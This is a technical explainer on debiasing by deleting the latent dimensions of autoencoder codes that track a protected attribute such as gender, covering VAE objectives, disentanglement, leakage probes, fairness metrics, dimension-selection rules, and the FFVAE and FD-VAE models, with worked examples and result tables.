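# Deleting the latent dimensions that encode a protected attribute: a debiasing baseline and its limits

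## Latent codes, protected attributes and the measures used

Deleting latent dimensions is a method for reducing bias in the decisions that machine-learning models make about people. A neural network first compresses a photograph or a personal record into a short vector of numbers, the latent code. An engineer looks for the latent dimensions (the individual coordinates of that vector) that track a characteristic such as gender, deletes them, and trains a second model on the remaining dimensions. This second model, the downstream classifier, makes the prediction, for example whether a borrower will default. The method is simple, so it is a natural baseline for more ambitious ones. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) used a deletion baseline of this kind to evaluate its own technique. Whether the method works depends on whether deleting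 a dimension that tracks gender also removes the information about gender from the code.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, which many papers call a sensitive attribute, is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give race, color, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. They reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea of withholding the attribute from the model, because a model can often infer the attribute from other features.

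A feature that correlates with the protected attribute is a proxy for it. Suppose a photo collection shows equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women but only 15% of the men have long hair. A rule that labels every long-haired person a woman and everyone else a man is right 82.5% of the time.

The deletion baseline applies the same precaution to a learned code instead of a table of features, so the same objection may apply. Deletion might work better on a learned code, though, because an engineer has some control over how a neural network arranges its code, whereas nobody can choose how information about gender is spread across the columns of a census record. The engineer might be able to train the network to put all of that information in one place.

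### The variational autoencoder

Much of the research on deletion uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. For each latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve of plausible values for that dimension. The model draws a sample z from the curve by taking some random noise ε from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computing

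z = μ + σ · ε

If the mean is 1, the standard deviation 0.5 and the noise −0.6, the sample is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.7. The decoder receives the samples for all the dimensions and outputs a reconstruction of the input. Writing the sample as a sum keeps the randomness outside the networks, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in the mean or standard deviation would alter the result.

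Training adjusts both networks to maximize the following quantity, averaged over the data:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here x is the input, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for it, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the input given the sampled code z. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder can rebuild the input well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares q(z|x) with a fixed prior p(z), a standard Gaussian in every dimension.

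For Gaussian distributions, each latent dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to the divergence. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input contributes zero and carries no information about the input, since its samples are the same noise whatever the picture shows. The dimension above, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, contributes about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The divergence therefore penalizes information, and training favors encoding it only where it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. Training uses no gender labels, so if a dimension comes to track gender, it does so because gender explains much of how the pixels look.

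Latent dimensions that don't improve reconstruction enough to offset their KL penalty collapse toward the prior. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, distinguish active dimensions, which the decoder uses, from passive ones, which it ignores. Mixed dimensions are active for some inputs and passive for others. When Clapham and colleagues put the dimensions on a common scale and kept the passive ones, downstream classifiers improved slightly but consistently, so a nearly constant dimension can still hold some information.

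A trained encoder gives two codes for the same input. The mean code is the vector of means, which is fixed for a given input. The sampled code adds noise, so it differs from one draw to the next. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training passes sampled codes to the decoder, whereas later users usually take the mean code. A property that training enforces on the sampled codes therefore need not hold for the mean codes.

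### Disentanglement

Disentanglement, the separation of factors such as gender into their own latent dimensions, has no agreed definition. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adopt a common one, in which a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor of variation and leaves the other factors mostly unchanged. In a perfectly disentangled code for faces, one dimension would encode gender, another the lighting, and another the angle of the head. Kim and Mnih note that such a code makes it easy to become insensitive to an unwanted factor by ignoring its dimensions. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to fairness. If the protected attribute and the prediction target are independent and are encoded in separate dimensions, an optimal classifier can ignore the attribute's dimensions,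 even when nobody has recorded the attribute.

Two modifications of the VAE aim at this property and recur throughout the literature. β-VAE multiplies the divergence by a constant β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 4, the dimension that cost 0.82 nats now costs 3.27. To see why a higher price should disentangle anything, Kim and Mnih split the average divergence into two parts:

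average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input. Pushing q(z) toward the prior helps because the prior's dimensions are independent of one another. But β-VAE cannot do this without also reducing I(x; z), which makes reconstructions worse.

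FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's own proposal, leaves the price of information at its ordinary level and adds a separate penalty with weight γ:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − γ · KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) )

The added divergence is the total correlation, which measures how far the latent dimensions are from being statistically independent. It compares the distribution of the codes with the distribution they would have if each dimension varied independently, and it is zero when the dimensions are independent. For two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, the formula in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives 0.51 nats.

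Computing the total correlation exactly is impractical for a large data set, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a classifier. They shuffle a batch of codes so that each dimension's value comes from a different image, and train the classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones. The worse the classifier performs, the closer the dimensions are to independence. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on their disentanglement score, compared with about 0.73 for the best β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error.

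Independence is a weaker property than disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that a code whose dimensions have all collapsed to the prior has a total correlation of zero but contains no information. Locatello and colleagues prove a more troublesome result in *Challenging Common Assumptions*. Any set of independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new dimension depend on every factor without changing the overall distribution.

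In a two-dimensional Gaussian example, one dimension, a, holds a person's apparent age and the other, b, holds the lighting. Replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new dimensions are still independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder can undo the rotation without loss. But each now has a correlation of 0.71 with age, so deleting either one leaves information about age in the other. The total correlation and the match with the prior are the same for both codes. Training without labels may still isolate age in practice, but only if the network architecture and the data happen to favor it.

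Kim and Mnih assume that factors vary independently, which they concede suits synthetic images better than most realistic ones. In photographs of people, gender correlates with hair length and makeup.

### Measuring what the code reveals

Mutual information expresses how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables u and v it is

MI(u, v) = E[ log( p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ) ]

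and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Take a group with equal numbers of women and men, so that gender amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty, and suppose that the sign of some latent dimension matches gender in 90% of cases for both women and men. The mutual information between sign and gender is then 0.53 bits. At 60% agreement it falls to 0.03 bits, and at 50% to zero.

Ordinary correlation is easier to compute than mutual information, but Clapham and colleagues note that it captures only linear dependence. If women's values in a dimension cluster tightly around −2 and +2 in equal numbers, and men's values cluster tightly around 0, the correlation with gender is zero but the mutual information is close to one bit. A search for gender that used only correlation would therefore miss this dimension.

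Estimating mutual information for a whole code is hard, so researchers often train a probe instead, which is a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from a frozen code. Creager and colleagues call their version an audit. They train an encoder on one part of the data, fix its weights, then train a small neural network on a separate part to predict the attribute from the code with the relevant dimension removed. If the probe succeeds, the remaining dimensions still contain information about the attribute. Researchers usually call this leakage. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) wrote that information can "leak" into a code when the protected attribute correlates with the label.

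A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 60% of the people in a test set are women, a probe that always answers "woman" scores 60%, so a score of 61% is almost no evidence of leakage, while 85% is strong evidence. Failure is less informative than success, since a larger probe might find what a small one missed. Similarly, the probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the code. For an evenly split attribute, an average loss of 0.7 bits on new data indicates that the code holds at least 0.3 bits about the attribute.

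### Measuring unfair decisions

Unlike leakage, which is a property of the code, fairness measures describe the predictions a downstream classifier makes from it. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions to be the same in both groups, and the demographic parity distance is the absolute difference between the two rates. A bank that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a distance of 0.15. Creager and colleagues point out that a code fully independent of the protected attribute guarantees a distance of zero for any classifier that uses only that code. A distance of zero does not guarantee that the code is independent, because the classifier may not use the information that leaks.

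Hardt and colleagues consider demographic parity seriously flawed, and a small example illustrates both of their objections. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A bank with perfect foresight lends to those 100 people, and its demographic parity distance is 0.20 even though it made no mistakes. A second bank approves 50 men, all of whom would repay, and 50 women, only 20 of whom would. Its distance is zero, but it rejects half of the creditworthy women and only a sixth of the creditworthy men.

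Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who deserve the favorable outcome. The bank with perfect foresight meets this requirement because it approves all such applicants in both groups, but the second bank does not, since it approves 83% of the deserving men and 50% of the deserving women. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among those who would default.

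### Three recurring data sets

The CelebA dataset, which accompanied *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no labels such as Male, Eyeglasses and HeavyMakeup. Many of the labels correlate with one another, and Creager and colleagues found it difficult to achieve both high accuracy and a low demographic parity distance on this dataset.

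dSprites consists of 737,280 small black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. It contains no people, but because researchers know exactly which factors produced each image, they can let one of them, such as shape, stand in for a protected attribute and check where it ends up in the code.

The Adult data set describes 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 118 fairness articles that used it, more than for any other data set. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) put that threshold at the 76th percentile of incomes overall but the 89th among women, so a model that predicts a low income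 for every woman is right about most of them.

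## Finding the sensitive dimensions and deleting them

The deletion baseline, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe in an appendix to *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, works as follows:

1. Train an encoder and freeze its weights.
2. Encode a set of people whose protected attribute is on record.
3. Score each latent dimension by how strongly it tracks the attribute, for instance by the size of its correlation with gender.
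4. Delete the dimension with the highest score, or the top few.
5. Train the downstream classifier on the remaining dimensions.
6. For every new person, compute the code, delete the same dimensions, and pass the rest to the classifier.

An engineer using a variational autoencoder must also choose between mean codes and sampled codes. On CelebA, Creager and colleagues drew a fresh sample of each code at every training step of the downstream classifier. When they used the mean codes instead, accuracy rose but the demographic parity distance got much worse. A likely reason is that sampling noise hides faint traces of the attribute.

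### A small example

Suppose an encoder produces three-dimensional codes, and the population consists of four equally common types of people:

| Type | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman B | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Man C | −0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Man D | −1.2 | −1 | 1 |

A bank trains a classifier on the full code and gets the rule "approve if z₁ + 0.3z₂ is positive". The four types score 1.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.5, so the bank approves every woman and no man, and the demographic parity distance is 1.

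The correlation with gender is 0.89 for z₁ and zero for z₂ and z₃, so the engineer deletes z₁ and retrains. Suppose the new rule is "approve if 0.8z₂ + 0.3z₃ is positive". The scores are now 1.1, −1.1, 0.5 and −0.5. The bank approves half of the women and half of the men, and the distance falls to zero. The bank doesn't need to know a new applicant's gender to apply the rule. If the applicant's code is (0.7, 0.4, −0.9), the bank discards the 0.7, computes 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.05, and narrowly approves the application.

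### The guarantee, and what it requires

The motivation for the method is the theorem mentioned earlier: if the remaining dimensions are jointly independent of the attribute, so is every prediction made from them. To prove it, write r for the vector of remaining dimensions and g for the classifier, so that the prediction is ŷ = g(r). Independence means that for any set S of possible codes,

P(r ∈ S | woman) = P(r ∈ S | man)

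Let S be the set of codes for which g outputs an approval. Then ŷ = 1 exactly when r is in S, and so

P(ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(r ∈ S | woman) = P(r ∈ S | man) = P(ŷ = 1 | man)

The approval rates are equal, so the demographic parity distance is zero. The proof assumes nothing about g, so it covers any architecture and any prediction target, even a classifier deliberately trained to discriminate. It does assume that r is the classifier's only input, so the guarantee no longer holds if the bank adds the applicant's occupation. Independence must also hold in the population where the bank uses the classifier, not just in the population the training data came from. The theorem guarantees only demographic parity, and a bank can satisfy that while treating creditworthy applicants very unequally, as the example of the two banks showed.

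The word "jointly" is essential because two dimensions can each be independent of gender and still determine it together. In the table, z₂ and z₃ are each 1 for half of the women and half of the men, so each alone has zero correlation and zero mutual information with gender. But z₂ and z₃ have the same sign for every woman and opposite signs for every man. A classifier that approves people when the product z₂z₃ is positive therefore approves all the women and none of the men. Its demographic parity distance is 1, whereas the earlier rule achieved 0 on the same code. A linear rule cannot compute this product, but a small neural network can learn it easily.

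z₂ and z₃ are also independent of each other, since all four combinations of their values are equally common. Even so, low scores for each remaining dimension do not establish that the guarantee applies, so an engineer has to test the remaining dimensions together.

### Choosing which dimensions to delete

The simplest rule selects dimensions by their correlation with the protected attribute. Creager and colleagues removed the single most correlated dimension in their baseline models.

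Mutual information also catches nonlinear relationships. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, used it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that encodes images and captions as vectors of about 500 numbers so that a search engine can match them. They estimated the mutual information between each dimension and the gender of the people pictured, then deleted the 100 highest-scoring dimensions from both the image and caption vectors. They describe the selection as greedy, but their algorithm computes all the scores only once, so a pair like z₂ and z₃ would both score zero and be kept.

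A third rule uses a trained probe. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict gender from the whole vector, then selected the dimensions that contributed most to its predictions. They argue that this improves on Wang and colleagues' rule because it accounts for dependencies between dimensions, and in principle a tree can do so by splitting on z₂ and then on z₃. But if two dimensions contain the same information, the forest can predict from either, so each may look less important than it would alone. Jung and colleagues usually obtained smaller gender gaps than with the mutual-information method, but the two methods also differed in how many dimensions they removed and what replaced them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection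 rule.

Every rule leaves open how many dimensions to delete. Jung and colleagues chose 50, roughly where the importance scores began to level off. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) used a mutual-information baseline that deleted 312, chosen to balance bias and search quality. Deleting more dimensions tends to remove more bias, but it also removes information unrelated to gender. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of deleted dimensions from 100 to 400, the share of searches that returned the right image among the top ten fell from 86.0% to 34.2%.

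The dimensions that a rule selects may not be specific to the attribute, and they may vary between datasets. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, used random forests to pick the 100 most important of CLIP's 512 dimensions for each of gender, race and age. The gender set shared 37 dimensions with the race set and 31 with the age set, more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. The age and race sets shared exactly 20. When they picked the top 100 gender dimensions separately on two collections of photographs, FairFace and FACET, only 40 were the same. An engineer who selects dimensions on one collection and deletes them on another may therefore be deleting many of the wrong ones.

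Designers can avoid the search by fixing the positions of the sensitive dimensions before training. Zhang and colleagues implemented two such models with ten-dimensional codes. They reserved the last one or two dimensions for the protected attribute in FFVAE, Creager and colleagues' model, and the last three in FD-VAE, which *README* (2020) introduced. A more recent model, *CAD-VAE* (2025), divides the code into four blocks, for the prediction target, the protected attribute, the information they share, and everything else. With fixed positions, designers need the attribute labels at step 1 instead of step 3, so protecting an attribute they did not anticipate means training a new encoder.

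### Dropping, constants and noise

An engineer can drop a sensitive dimension, set it to the same constant for everyone or, as Creager and colleagues suggest, replace it with independent noise. All three remove the same information, because neither a constant nor noise drawn independently of the person contains information about them. The encoder's own sampling noise does not remove this information, because the encoder adds it to a mean that still tracks the attribute. A classifier trained from scratch on the altered codes can learn to ignore the constant or the noise, although noise may slow learning when data are scarce.

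The choice matters more when the downstream model already exists and nobody intends to retrain it. A captioning system, for example, may feed image vectors to a language model that accepts only inputs of a fixed length, which rules out dropping. The replacement values should then resemble values that the model encountered in training. Jung and colleagues fill each deleted position with its average over photographs whose gender the random forest could not determine with confidence. They compared this neutral average with zeros and with Gaussian noise on XVLM, another model that matches images to text:

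| Replacement | Classification accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) | Right image ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original code) | 55.70 | 10.71 | 81.42 |
| Zeros | 54.66 | 8.78 | 71.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.85 | 8.59 | 68.32 |
| Neutral average | 53.65 | 8.11 | 73.82 |

The gender gap is the average difference between women and men across 52 classes of people, such as carpenters. Replacing the sensitive dimensions with noise lowered accuracy by almost 13 points and narrowed the gap barely more than zeros did. The neutral average gave the smallest gap and the best search results of the three, but zeros preserved slightly more accuracy. Zeros may be an even better choice in a variational autoencoder, because its training pulls every dimension toward a distribution centered at zero.

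### Combined groups

A classifier can be fair to each gender and each race without being fair to every combination of the two. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that gives a positive result only to Black men and white women. If all four groups are the same size, the positive rate is 50% for each gender and each race, but zero for Black women and white men.

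To protect a group such as women over 60, an engineer therefore deletes the dimensions for gender and age. The guarantee also holds here if the remaining dimensions are independent of gender and age combined into a single attribute with four values: older women, younger women, older men and younger men. It is not enough for them to be independent of gender and age separately.

Where no positions are reserved, there are two ways to choose which dimensions to delete. One is to score the dimensions against gender and age separately and delete the top-scoring dimension for each. The other, which Creager and colleagues used for their baselines, is to score them against membership of the combined group and delete the top two.

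The second way can miss a dimension that encodes a protected attribute. Suppose half the population are women and a fifth of each gender is over 60. A dimension that encodes gender perfectly has a correlation of only 0.33 with being a woman over 60, because most women are younger. Now suppose two other dimensions, one for gray hair and one for wrinkles, each have a correlation of 0.6 with being over 60, regardless of gender. Each then has a correlation of 0.40 with being a woman over 60, so the rule deletes both and keeps the dimension that encodes gender.

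### Comparison with dropping a column

The main weakness of deleting a latent dimension, as of removing the gender column from a table, is that proxies for the protected attribute can remain. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such feature reveals little about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can reveal a good deal. A classifier trained without the gender column may then compute essentially the same function as one trained with it. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to deleting latent dimensions.

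Deleting a latent dimension is in some respects harder than deleting a gender column. The column has a heading, but finding a sensitive dimension takes labeled examples. A latent dimension might also mix gender with makeup or lighting, while the column contains only gender. Deleting the dimension can therefore discard information that the prediction task needs and still leave some information about gender behind.

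Removing a column can still reduce the difference in approval rates with almost no loss of accuracy, as Höltgen and Oliver (2025) found in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. Part of their explanation concerns logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If the model includes a gender column, it adds the same amount to every woman's total. Suppose that amount is −0.4. A man whose total is 0.2 gets a probability of 0.55 and passes a threshold of 0.5. A woman with otherwise identical features has a total of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45, so she fails. Without the column, both get the same result.

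The same reasoning applies to a logistic regression trained on latent codes, where a dimension that closely tracks gender can act much like a gender column. Deleting it may narrow the gap in approval rates even if the remaining dimensions are far from independent of gender. But no theorem guarantees this then, so the engineer has to measure the gap for each classifier.

### Why the method serves as a baseline

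Deletion takes little compute once the encoder is trained. Jung and colleagues trained their random forest on the codes of 20,000 photographs in 55 seconds, and altering the code added less than a hundredth of a millisecond per image when the model was in use. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues updated each of their autoencoders a million times on CelebA. An engineer who has used deletion to protect gender and now wants to protect age can keep the encoder, score the dimensions again and train a new downstream classifier. Different users can also remove different subsets of the sensitive dimensions from the same code, as Wan and colleagues point out about disentangled codes.

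The method requires attribute labels only for the people in step 2, which helps because, as Creager and colleagues note, legal restrictions can make such information difficult to collect from users. The labels can also be rough. Wang and colleagues inferred gender from words in each image's human-written captions, though they warn that errors in such labels could introduce new biases.

A more elaborate debiasing method should at least outperform this simple baseline. But doing so is weak evidence for the new method if the baseline can delete only one dimension and the attribute is spread over several, because the baseline could lose for that reason alone. A fairer comparison varies the number of deleted dimensions and reports accuracy and demographic parity distance at each setting.

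## Training the code so that deletion should suffice

An ordinary variational autoencoder may spread information about gender over many latent dimensions, so that deleting one or two removes little of it. Creager and colleagues therefore designed the Flexibly Fair VAE, or FFVAE, which uses attribute labels during training to give each protected attribute its own dimension and to make the rest of the code independent of that attribute. Two later models, FD-VAE and CAD-VAE, also set aside a block of dimensions for information related to both the protected attribute and the prediction target.

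### The FFVAE objective

FFVAE splits the latent code into two blocks. Block b has one sensitive dimension bⱼ for each protected attribute aⱼ, and block z holds everything else. (In earlier sections, z stood for the whole code.) After training, an engineer can choose which of the labeled attributes to protect and delete their dimensions.

Creager and colleagues set three aims for the code:

- Each bⱼ should have high mutual information with its attribute aⱼ.
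- z should be independent of every bⱼ.
- The sensitive dimensions should be independent of one another.

Dimensions within z may depend on one another, since nobody needs to delete them separately. FactorVAE would penalize that dependence too.

Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z,b) + α · log p(a|b)] − γ · KL( q(z,b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ) ) − KL( q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b) )

The first term, log p(x|z,b), is the usual reconstruction term. The decoder receives both blocks. If it received only z, z would have to encode gender for the decoder to rebuild a face accurately.

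The second term rewards codes in which b predicts the attributes. The model turns bⱼ into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−bⱼ). If a woman's gender dimension is 2, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to her being a woman, and the term is log 0.88 = −0.13. If her gender dimension is −2, the probability is 0.12 and the term is −2.13. Because the model applies no further network to bⱼ, information about gender improves the prediction only if it is in the gender dimension. The weight α sets how much these predictions matter relative to reconstruction.

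The third term, with weight γ, is a total correlation between blocks. Creager and colleagues estimate it as Kim and Mnih did, with a classifier that learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, but they shuffle whole blocks. A shuffled code combines one person's z with a second person's gender dimension and a third person's age dimension. If the classifier gives a code a 0.8 probability of being real, the log ratio is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so such codes are about four times as common among the real codes as among the shuffled ones. The estimate is the average of this log ratio over real codes. Training alternates between one update of the classifier and one of the autoencoder, and the autoencoder's updates make real and shuffled codes harder to tell apart.

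The last term is the ordinary penalty on information. Its prior is a standard Gaussian for z and uniform for b, so it doesn't pull the sensitive dimensions toward zero. The encoder outputs b without sampling noise, because adding noise did not improve the results.

Creager and colleagues measured how the two weights, α and γ, affected the mutual information gap, a score that is high when one dimension holds much more information about a factor than any other dimension does. Raising α improved the score. Raising γ improved it when α was at least 300 but lowered it when α was 200 or less, probably because training became unstable. The best scores came from settings with γ well below α.

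### When deleting b is enough

Take a single protected attribute a with its sensitive dimension b. The leakage after deletion is I(a; z), the mutual information between the attribute and the remaining dimensions, and it obeys

I(a; z) ≤ I(b; z) + H(a|b)

where H(a|b), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about a that is left once b is known. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pair (a, b) tells at least as much about z as a does alone, so I(a; z) ≤ I(a, b; z).
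2. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(a, b; z) = I(b; z) + I(a; z|b).
3. Given b, z cannot remove more uncertainty about a than there is, so I(a; z|b) ≤ H(a|b).

Leakage is therefore zero if b is independent of z and determines a. The bound also applies to decisions based on z, because no computation on z can add information about a. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses this fact to show that a demographic parity guarantee for a set of protected attributes also covers every subset.

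Even if b predicts the attribute perfectly, a classifier may still be able to predict it from z after b is deleted. Suppose b is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so that H(a|b) is zero, and z records whether a person has long hair. With the hair-length proportions used earlier, a classifier can still guess gender from z with 82.5% accuracy. The leakage is 0.33 bits, all from the term I(b; z). Training for reconstruction favors such a code because the decoder can't determine a person's hair length from b alone.

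The γ term instead favors having z record how long a person's hair is compared with others of the same gender. The decoder can combine this with b to recover the actual length, but z alone is independent of gender.

Making z independent of b is not enough either. Suppose b is positive for 40% of people, all women, negative for another 40%, all men, and zero for the remaining 20%, half of them women. Then b predicts gender with 90% accuracy. Let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability at every value of b, but where b = 0, let z be 1 for women and −1 for men. Then z is independent of b, but it equals 1 for 60% of all women and 40% of all men. A bank that approves everyone with z = 1 has a demographic parity distance of 0.20. The leakage is only 0.03 bits, well below the upper limit of H(a|b) = 0.2 bits.

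FFVAE's two weighted terms address the two parts of the bound, but not equally well. The model's average loss when predicting a from b cannot be smaller than H(a|b), so a population loss of 0.05 bits guarantees that the second part is at most 0.05 bits. The first part has no such guarantee, because a weak classifier may fail to separate real codes from shuffled ones even when z and b depend on each other, and the estimated penalty is then too low.

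Other models with the same split rely on different penalties. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, includes a proposition that if the kept block is independent of the attribute, replacing the sensitive block with noise makes the whole code independent of it too. Training still has to make the kept block independent, and *FairNVT* acknowledges that exact independence is difficult to achieve in practice. Its orthogonality constraint on the two blocks aims at lower correlation, a weaker property than independence. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a model for predicting mobility, targets the leakage directly, with an objective that favors kept codes from which a predictor guesses the protected attribute badly.

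### Correlated protected attributes

With several protected attributes, FFVAE's aims can conflict. If b₁ determines gender and b₂ determines age group, then b₁ and b₂ share at least as much information as gender and age group do. If 60% of the women in a data set and 40% of the men are over 60, gender and age group share 0.03 bits. Two dimensions that predict them perfectly therefore cannot be independent, and the γ term cannot reach its optimum.

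Training involves a trade-off between two problems. If both predictions stay accurate, deleting only the gender dimension leaves the age dimension, from which a classifier can guess gender correctly 60% of the time. If training instead makes the age dimension less accurate, H(a|b) rises for age, and z may hold the missing information because the decoder still needs it to draw wrinkles and gray hair. Deleting both dimensions avoids the first problem but not the second.

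Creager and colleagues note that research on disentanglement offers little guidance on correlated attributes. For their CelebA experiment, they chose Chubby, Eyeglasses and Male as the protected attributes, partly because these correlate relatively weakly with one another.

### FFVAE's results

The clearest test used DSpritesUnfair, a version of dSprites that Creager and colleagues sampled so that shape correlates with horizontal position. They turned each factor into a yes/no attribute and gave FFVAE labels for shape and scale. A downstream classifier then predicted which half of the image the object was in, a label not used to train the encoder.

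When shape was the protected attribute, no baseline reduced the demographic parity distance by more than about 0.05, including β-VAE and FactorVAE with one dimension deleted. FFVAE with its shape dimension deleted removed almost all of the distance and lost very little accuracy. One baseline was FFVAE with γ = 0, which trains b to predict the attributes but does not make z independent of b, and its failure is consistent with the hair-length example. When scale was the protected attribute, every model was accurate and had a low distance, but this case was easy because scale did not correlate with position. For groups defined by both shape and scale, FFVAE was at least as accurate as the baselines at nearly every level of the distance.

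FFVAE's advantage is partly due to the setup. FFVAE had shape labels during training, while β-VAE and FactorVAE did not, and only one dimension could be deleted from each of those two models. Creager and colleagues also trained each model with many settings and plotted only the best trade-offs, meaning those that no other setting beat on both accuracy and distance, so a single training run could do worse than the plots show.

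Results on real data were mixed. The Communities and Crime dataset contains about 120 statistics for each of 1,994 US neighborhoods. The protected attributes were the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the percentage of residents who do not speak English well, and the target was the rate of violent crime. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines, though not for every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues attribute its advantage to the extra information in the attribute labels. FactorVAE was usually the best baseline.

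The target on CelebA was HeavyMakeup. The classifier that estimates the γ term did not scale well to these images, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a biased statistical estimator. They compared FFVAE with β-VAE on three groups and twelve combinations of two attributes. For men without eyeglasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of demographic parity distance. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses, it produced no solution with a low distance. Creager and colleagues conclude that no model performed robustly across all subgroups in the real data.

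Four years later, the lead author described further limits in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023). Creager calls the need for demographic labels during training somewhat onerous. Such supervision is hard to apply to models that companies pre-train on huge web datasets, and VAEs trained without labels can struggle when factors correlate strongly. Creager suggests correcting these models after pre-training, perhaps with human feedback, but warns that a correction might improve fairness scores for the code while leaving disparities in the predictions.

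### FD-VAE: a third block for shared information

FFVAE can also delete information that the downstream classifier needs. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, tested this on CelebA with gender as the protected attribute and human annotators' labels of attractiveness as the target. The annotators labeled women attractive more often than men (the correlation between the two labels is −0.40). Attractiveness could be predicted with 67.4% accuracy from FFVAE's sensitive block, which is deleted, and with 62.2% accuracy from the block that remains. The setup probably exaggerated the loss, because Park and colleagues gave FFVAE 30 sensitive dimensions out of 60, whereas Creager and colleagues used one per attribute, and a larger block has more room for other information.

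Their own model, FD-VAE, has three blocks of 20 dimensions each: a target block, a protected block and a mutual block. A total correlation penalty pushes the blocks toward independence, and two pairs of classifiers determine what the target and protected blocks encode. The first pair predicts the target from the target block and gender from the protected block, and the encoder is trained to help them. The second pair predicts gender from the target block and the target from the protected block, and the encoder is trained to make them fail. Features that predict both gender and the target, attractiveness, are therefore penalized in either block. The decoder still needs them to rebuild the face, so they tend to end up in the mutual block.

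After training, the engineer freezes the encoder and deletes the protected block. The mutual block then passes through one extra layer, trained so that a classifier cannot predict gender from its output. The downstream classifier receives the sum of this output and the target block.

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for attractiveness. The equal opportunity gap compares men and women among faces labeled attractive, and the equalized odds gap averages it with the corresponding gap among other faces. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to all four combinations of gender and label, so random guessing scores 50%.

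| Method | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 27.2 | 28.7 | 70.6 | 65.3 |
| β-VAE, most correlated dimensions deleted | 21.1 | 22.1 | 68.7 | 64.6 |
| FactorVAE, most correlated dimensions deleted | 20.7 | 23.4 | 69.0 | 64.9 |
| FFVAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
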